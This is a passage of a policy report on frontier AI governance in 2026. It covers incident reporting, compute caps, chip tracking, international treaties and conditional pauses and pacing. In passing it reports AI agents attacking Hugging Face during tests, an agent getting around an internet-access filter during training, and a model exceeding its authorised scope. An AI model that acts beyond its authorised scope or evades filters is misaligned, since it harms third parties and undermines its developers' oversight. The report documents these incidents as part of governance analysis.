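The condition on catastrophic risk has a practical flaw. A company may need a full investigation to find out whether an incident shows increased risk, and until the company decides that it does, the state has no report to base its questions on. Legislators clearly chose to require injury in the other categories, but they probably didn't expect a model under test to attack an outside company without injuring anyone.

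California has turned to more general laws instead. On 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests and calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The case could establish that careless testing is unlawful, but a lawsuit filed months after the attack can't replace prompt reports.

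### Proposed changes to incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. Companies would have to report theft of a model or loss of control even if no harm resulted. To limit the work, they could send routine reports at regular intervals and urgent ones only for the worst incidents. Regulators would also need powers to investigate, since they can't tell from a short summary how long an escape went unnoticed or whether there had been earlier warnings.

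They also criticise state laws that limit what officials can share about internal use. A state agency could receive the first evidence of a national-security threat and be unable to pass it to the federal officials best placed to respond.

OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not the German wiki, whose pages were public. Because the amendment would create a duty to monitor, legislators would still have to change the definition of a reportable incident. Engadget also says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill debated that year was SB 1047.

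Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the Hugging Face attack. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would decide which models to cover, so it could include models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

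After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). These rules would apply while a company is still testing a model, before most existing duties begin.

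## Moratoria and caps on large training runs

None of the laws described so far prohibits a company from training a model because of its size, but several proposals would. Some call for a moratorium, which halts a class of training runs for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. Others call for a compute cap, which is a standing prohibition on runs that use more than a stated amount of compute. The two overlap in practice because most proposed caps would end once developers could show that larger models were safe.

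A complete proposal has to settle five things:

- Scope: which activities must stop. A ban on training leaves existing models in use, while a ban on possession doesn't.
- Threshold: which models or training runs the halt covers.
- Duration: how long it lasts.
- Condition for resuming: what developers must show before they can train larger models again, and who judges the evidence.
- Enforcer: who checks compliance and acts against violations.

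### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use that time to agree on shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

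The threshold was hard to apply because "more powerful than GPT-4" could refer to training compute, size or ability. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's training compute nor its number of parameters, so a rival couldn't tell whether a planned model would exceed GPT-4 on either measure. Nobody can test a model's ability before training it. The wording also left it unclear whether OpenAI could keep training GPT-4 itself.

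The condition for resuming was vague too. The letter argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident the risks were manageable, but it didn't specify who would judge this or what would happen if six months wasn't enough.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5, but complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its next flagship model, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Governments didn't impose a moratorium either. Later proposals mostly express the threshold as a number of operations and would have someone other than the laboratories enforce it.

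### PauseAI's proposal

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept the comparison with GPT-4 but defined what counts as more powerful. A general AI system qualifies if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or is likely to surpass GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in medical images, are exempt.

The compute figure is stricter than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that much compute, so repeating that training run exactly would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". The third criterion could cover efficient models that stay below both numbers, but it depends on forecasts of ability, a problem the open letter also had.

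PauseAI wants all United Nations members to sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval to release models and to carry out any training run above a certain size (PauseAI suggests one billion parameters). The agency would allow training runs beyond GPT-4 only if the developer could guarantee the system's safety. No developer can currently do that for a leading model, so the rule would in effect prohibit these runs.

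PauseAI's proposed halt would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and it would be permanent if the safety problem proved unsolvable. PauseAI urges individual countries, above all the United States, to start at once, though it doesn't expect any of them to hold back for long unless the others do too.

### Miotti's treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty with two thresholds. Governments would regulate models trained with more than 10^21 FLOP (the "Danger Threshold"), for instance by requiring outside audits and protection against theft, and prohibit models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP (the "Moratorium Threshold"). A single H100 chip, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaches the lower threshold in about 29 days, so a student could train a model that falls in the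 regulated category.

The prohibition covers military and civilian models, and it extends to possessing and using them. If Model 3 already existed when the treaty took effect, its owner would have to stop running it and delete it. This would be very hard to enforce for published models, because anyone may have a copy.

Another technical problem is that Miotti defines FLOP as calculations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train large models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. The treaty has no rule for converting these calculations into 32-bit ones, so a developer could argue that a run in 16-bit numbers contained hardly any FLOP in the treaty's sense.

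Each government would at first enforce the treaty on its own territory. It would report where its large groups of chips are and rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run "before or immediately after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold". Governments would then negotiate the creation of an international agency, which could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could itself build human-level and superhuman AI safely. The agency would therefore judge its own readiness, which is awkward for such a consequential decision.

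In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil recommend that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national caps immediately, without waiting for the treaty, and that the first country to do so draft the international version.

### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues concentrate on the fifth element, enforcement. Their "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily halt training above a chosen threshold by controlling access to chips in three ways:

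- Changes to the hardware: a chip might stop after a set number of operations, need a licence to keep working, or connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips.
- Tracking: a worldwide register would record who owns the chips, and sellers would check the identity of buyers.
- Legal limits: governments would restrict exports and set quotas for production.

They compare the division of labour to taxation. A legislature sets the rate, employers withhold the tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for cheating. Similarly, a chip that stops at its limit prevents a violation, while an inspection finds one afterwards.

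Suppose a regulator licensed each chip for 10^20 operations at a time. A cluster of 10,000 chips could then perform 10^24 operations, which would take about 69 hours, before its owner had to renew the licences. Answering users' questions (inference) would use up the allowance just as fast as training, so the regulator would still need a way to tell the two apart before renewing.

Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these tools aren't ready, particularly the changes to hardware. Governments could introduce identity checks and export controls much sooner.

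### Leaving the decision to safety institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals set several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's, for example, would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

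The paper's own proposed treaty has no fixed cap. Government AI safety institutes, such as the British one, would choose a compute threshold and evaluate every model above it at intervals during its development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and an international laboratory would get no exemption. Both the United States and China would need to join for the treaty to be effective.

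The proposal is unclear about the burden of proof. Developers must convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to halt development only if the institutes determine that it does. An institute often won't be able to tell whether the risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science and quote the British institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. The treaty would work much like a cap if doubt is enough to stop a run, but otherwise most runs would continue.

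The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three work, designed the treaty mainly to prevent humans from losing control of AI, and left mass unemployment and extreme inequality for possible later work.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming much more capable. A longer version from 2025 sets out the draft agreement article by article, with commentary.

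The draft sorts training runs by their compute:

- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the run is illegal.
- For further training of a model that existed before the agreement, the prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because training methods would probably improve before the agreement took effect. The cap is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025. They point out that arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required its members to scrap dozens of warships.

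The counting rule avoids Miotti's problem with 32-bit numbers. A developer counts the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the total. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, as in the draft's measure of chip performance, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24 and is illegal.

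A run in the monitored range would go through four steps:

1. The developer's government reports the run to the coalition's technical body before it starts. The report includes all the code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the training data.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site check that the code uses only methods from an approved list.
3. Inspectors from both countries approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes.
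4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it finds worrying abilities, it can pause that run or a whole class of runs.

The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, unless the United States or China objected.

### Tracking the chips

The coalition would need to know where the chips are to enforce these thresholds. Within 120 days, each government would have to place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Companies could keep their chips and data centres, but they would need approval to move any chips. Broken chips would count as working until an inspector certified their destruction.

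Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90 per cent of the market for the main processors in AI chips, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

At the declared sites, inspectors would need to check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. They could install cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat some of the declared computations and compare the results. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training involves far more communication between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could run a chatbot but would struggle to train a new model. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect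 secure monitoring devices inside the chips to take another two to five years to develop.

The system would be weakest at detecting small groups of chips. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could stay undeclared, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. Training Model 1 on them would take 13 days. Its developer would need approval to train it, but could do so on chips that no inspector watches. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness because the chip limit is mainly meant to make runs above 10^24 FLOP impractical.

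### Who would enforce the draft

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Countries could request surprise inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, but the council would have to approve each one. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on their intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would be entitled to asylum.

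If a country broke the rules, other countries would normally impose sanctions first. As a last resort, they could sabotage its data centres by cyberattack or destroy them by military force, even if it had never joined the agreement. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but non-members would not have promised this. There is debate about whether such threats would deter a determined government.

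### Weak points in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues call the thresholds in their plan best guesses and say that neither the American nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They therefore also propose a gradual version that starts with transparency measures.

Scher and colleagues chose to keep chips in existence so that people could go on using existing AI, but they acknowledge that this is risky. A government that abandoned the agreement could begin a large training run quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry if the coalition had destroyed all the chips. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers, though they think uncontrolled development of superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

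The cap's most serious weakness is that it limits training but leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models weren't obviously able to speed up AI research very much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once a model can do serious harm or help to design its successor, inspectors must also monitor what people use it for, which is much more intrusive. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the danger of serious harm. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, and a cap adopted afterwards would have left it there. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would get harder the longer governments waited, so by their reasoning the plan is already less secure than when they wrote it.

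### The example models under each proposal

The table assumes that a developer wants to start training each model after the proposal has taken effect.

| | PauseAI | Miotti | Bilge | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (1.8 × 10^22 FLOP) | Needs the agency's approval | Regulated | Below the thresholds | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Model 2 (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP) | Prohibited if likely to surpass GPT-4 | Prohibited | International laboratory only | Prohibited |
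| Model 3 (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) | Prohibited unless guaranteed safe | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Model 4 (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP) | Prohibited unless guaranteed safe | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Model 1 is below the EU's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model, but under the MIRI draft its developer would need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. Model 2's developer has only documentation and copyright duties in the EU, but the model's training compute is more than six times MIRI's cap. On 10,000 chips, the training run would pass the cap on the third of its 18 days.

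If the models already existed when the MIRI agreement took effect, their owners could keep using them and train them a little more. By the 6ND formula, the limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 240 billion further tokens for Model 2, 41 billion for Model 3 and 17 billion for Model 4. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from the inspectors, who could refuse it. The small firm that fine-tunes Model 4 on medical text would stay below that threshold. The draft doesn't expressly add successive runs together, so a company might try to split a large modification into many small runs, and any below 10^22 FLOP wouldn't need approval.

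### Why a cap might have to fall

Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving under a cap, even one below the amounts of compute in common use. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap as methods improved. The compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and the table applies that rate to MIRI's thresholds. The cost column assumes each chip rents for $2 an hour.

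| Years after the start | Cap | Monitoring starts at | Cost of the smallest monitored run | Largest undeclared group of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | $14,000 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | $4,600 | 5 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | $1,500 | 2 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP | $500 | Less than one H100 |
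| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | $170 | Less than one H100 |

Inspectors would have to track individual chips within three years, and the cap would prohibit Model 1 by the fourth year. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A cap that governments reviewed once a year, as in Miotti's treaty, could be far too high for months after such a discovery. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

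### Limits on research

The alternative to a rapidly falling cap is to slow improvements in algorithms and chips. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict methods for spreading training across many small sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each topic as prohibited or monitored. Member states couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and officials could interview researchers and track where they work.

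The number of people affected depends on how broadly officials interpret the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and roughly a million work for the most important chip companies.

The draft permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. But a discovery made for one application can also advance general abilities. Suppose a university team working on medical images finds a way to train neural networks with half the usual compute. The method might work equally well for language models, so the team might not be allowed to publish it. Safety research has the same difficulty. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings, which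 also made chatbots much more useful.

Even permitted research would slow down. The hardware for a run just above 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000 to rent, which many university groups can afford, but the run would need the same approval from two governments as one of nearly 10^24 FLOP. It could also use only methods on the approved list. A researcher with a new method would have to test it in smaller experiments, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

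In the United States, a ban on publication would also raise a constitutional question. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. Courts still haven't resolved whether that rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the main test case, against a magazine, in 1979. An algorithm for training chatbots has far more peaceful uses than a bomb design, so a ban on publishing the algorithm would probably be harder to defend in court.

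PauseAI also wants governments to consider limiting hardware improvements and the publication of more efficient training methods. Miotti's treaty relies on lower thresholds instead of restricting research. Researchers could still publish, but the regulations would cover more and more of their experiments.

### How a cap would end

The MIRI draft sets no fixed duration for the halt, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team says could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and broad agreement that their methods would work for superintelligence. Lifting the halt would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Governments could add their own conditions, for instance on unemployment.

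Finke examined how arms control and environmental treaties end and found that none of them states the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mostly regulate how a single country can leave. He compares several ways to end a compute cap:

- With no exit clause, a treaty generally binds its members until they all agree to end it. It could therefore continue after the danger had passed.
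- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Companies that expect the cap to expire can also spend the time preparing for a race.
- A council of experts could judge the remaining risk more accurately. Governments might not accept its verdict, however, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be more willing to take risks.

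Finke recommends combining an initial fixed period for the cap with conditions for raising it. A new organisation, set up at the start, would work out those conditions during the fixed period. Governments could sign before they agreed on what counts as safe, but they would postpone the hardest negotiation until after they had accepted the cap's drawbacks.

Under his plan, a country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as a rival outside the treaty catching up, if it gave four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest that a leading data centre has been built. This notice period would give the other members little time to react. A country that already had 100,000 H100s could obey the cap during the notice period, start training the day it ended, and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP about 29 days later.

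## Pauses triggered by capability, risk or speed

A compute cap prohibits a large training run whether or not the resulting model would be dangerous. A conditional pause begins only when a developer or regulator finds a stated capability, risk or failure of safeguards, and it ends when the developer has fixed the problem. AI companies have promised such pauses since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. Their leaders now want rules that would slow the whole industry. Some members of Congress would go further and ban superintelligence, which usually means AI much more capable than people at almost everything.

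### Promises to stop

In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which quotes this promise, says Meta and OpenAI made similar ones in 2025.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls such promises "if-then commitments". Typically, a company names a dangerous ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with this ability would need. It then tests its models, and if one has the ability before the safeguards are ready, the company holds back until they are.

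Karnofsky admits that many of these commitments were vague and thinly justified. He defends them as first versions that companies can test and revise while research on AI risks matures, which could take decades. However, the freedom to revise commitments also allows companies to drop them.

Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since written that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If a few months isn't a significant lead, the condition for pausing will seldom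 be met. If every company adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause.

Anthropic has still made a similar promise by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code has no exception for companies in a close race, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, the company began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

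OpenAI announced a broader pause later that month, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as halting "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of those models. If it applies to all three, ordinary pre-training could have continued, since a model that is only learning to predict text doesn't use tools. The press generally took the phrase to mean training had stopped. Either way, the pause didn't affect OpenAI's less capable models.

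OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported, but it didn't set a date or name anyone outside the company to judge the safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the September pause in the past tense and mentions "a real competitive cost", but doesn't give the pause's length or explain what had changed by the time it ended.

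### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In August, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

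It then postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the parameters better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows what its developers intend. He denied that an incident had prompted it. If the improvements aren't good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

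Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reports that smaller-scale research and development has continued. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It also requires the most sensitive models to run on clusters that few employees can access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

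Customers would have noticed little of this. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The postponed run would have produced a later model, so any effect on products will appear in 2027.

### Who could check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. Anthropic alone also decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. Watching the company's data centres wouldn't show whether pre-training had been delayed, because the company can use the chips for other research or to answer customers' questions in the meantime.

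Tech Trenches itself notes that Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The prospectus described the delay as "more than a month" long and listed it among the risks to investors. A company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something. It is harder to know whether the run would have been ready in November, since large technical projects are often delayed for ordinary reasons.

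Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could answer that question. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and could in principle have asked for the original schedule. But its November report was about how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blog thezvi argues that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

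OpenAI's leaders complain that they make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company has less reason to pause if it can't tell whether its rivals are pausing too.

### The case for pacing

"Pacing" is the 2026 term for deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it, but the idea is older. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. It proposed no rate and no way of measuring it.

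Employees of AI companies called for pacing in a letter in July 2026, and Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said he had hardened his position because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents might do beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could create networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

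The essay set out three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the governments of those countries would seek wider coordination, including with China. Amodei acknowledged that some joint limits would need government support for legal reasons. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. If every other leading company also waited, Anthropic's six weeks would provide between 6 and 12 per cent of that extra time.

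Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, WLRN reports. President Trump rejected the idea two days later and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for federal legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes that safe development is possible. He proposes five rules for companies at or near the frontier:

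1. Companies would assess risks before they release a model, and also when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release or stop its training and internal use.
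3. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside the bank's staff.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security measures.

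For the last rule, Amodei considered limiting how much compute companies use to make models more capable. He prefers capability thresholds, which the agency would set. A compute limit would be easier to enforce, but it would restrict a company with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one.

Amodei opposes stopping all development before anyone has found a specific danger, but the rules on testing and capability thresholds would allow conditional pauses of individual training runs. Critics who want a full ban consider such pauses insufficient.

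The rules would also be much stronger than a bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress only weeks earlier. Under that draft, the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model's release if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. No other federal body could have ordered a halt. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. After the draft leaked in October, Anthropic had promised to revise the part on state laws.

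The November outline has no bill text or sponsor, as Tech Trenches notes, and its strictness will depend on several details. Thezvi suspects that an unwilling company could turn any risk assessment into a formality, however it is specified. The audits could also become a formality unless Congress defines "unacceptable risk" and gives the agency enough staff to challenge a company's own tests.

### How a waiting period would work

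The waiting period is the most original of the five proposals because the speed of development triggers it. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors without human involvement, and each generation does so faster than the last. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon. UA.News reports that he compares a wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

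A company wouldn't be idle during the wait, since it could continue its research with the older model. It would lose only the extra speed that the new one offers. Suppose that research for a successor takes S days with the old model and F days with the new one, and that the company has to wait w days before it switches. The research then takes:

T = F + w × (1 − F ÷ S)

Each day of waiting delays the successor by half a day if the new model doubles the speed of research, and by nine-tenths of a day if it makes research ten times as fast. The figures in the table are for research that would take 120 days with the old model.

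| Wait | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 93 days |

The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives researchers only modest help, and it becomes more restrictive as self-improvement accelerates. With a tenfold speed-up, a 90-day wait would remove three-quarters of the time saved, and a 14-day wait about an eighth. The calculation leaves out the training run, which takes weeks or months however quickly the research goes.

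Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work can continue once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei calls this a first step and may lengthen the wait. At this length, the main benefit is that human researchers have two weeks to study the model before it starts to influence its successor.

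Tech Trenches criticises the exemption because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Safety research is often hard to separate from capability research. A model that finds errors in training data, for example, makes the next model both better behaved and more capable. The blog also says there is no sign that anyone outside the company checks the 14-day period or keeps a public record of how the company uses the model.

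A law would have to specify when to start counting time. If it counted from the end of training, a company could use partly trained versions beforehand, or declare a model finished and keep improving it. Counting from the first version that passes a capability threshold would prevent this, but someone would have to test versions during training. A law that covered only much more capable models would also give companies a reason to release improvements in smaller steps.

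### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's leaders published their statement within hours of Amodei's essay. They propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. In his own post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI's leaders also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

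To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower numbers are better.

Developers can forecast perplexity before a large run by extrapolating from smaller ones, because it is a direct function of the loss that scaling laws describe. This gives it one advantage as a trigger over hacking or biology skills, which developers can't forecast nearly as well.

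Perplexity is a poor measure for comparing companies, however. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. One reason is that models divide text into tokens in different ways. If two models give the same overall probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first could have a perplexity of 7.4 and the second only 5.0, although they predict the passage equally well. A regulator could correct for this by measuring predictions per character and requiring everyone to use the same secret test text.

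Perplexity may also miss the most important improvements, which is a harder problem. The reinforcement learning behind much recent progress doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text. A model could therefore become far more dangerous during post-training while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse. The other evaluations would have to detect this, and OpenAI hasn't specified them.

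Pachocki had already called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI has since decided to publish how its perplexity changes over time. Its statement contains no numerical limits, and UA.News notes that it does not cover the role of government or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's outline is stronger on enforcement, but OpenAI's is more ambitious in one respect, because its limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned model.

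### Bans on superintelligence

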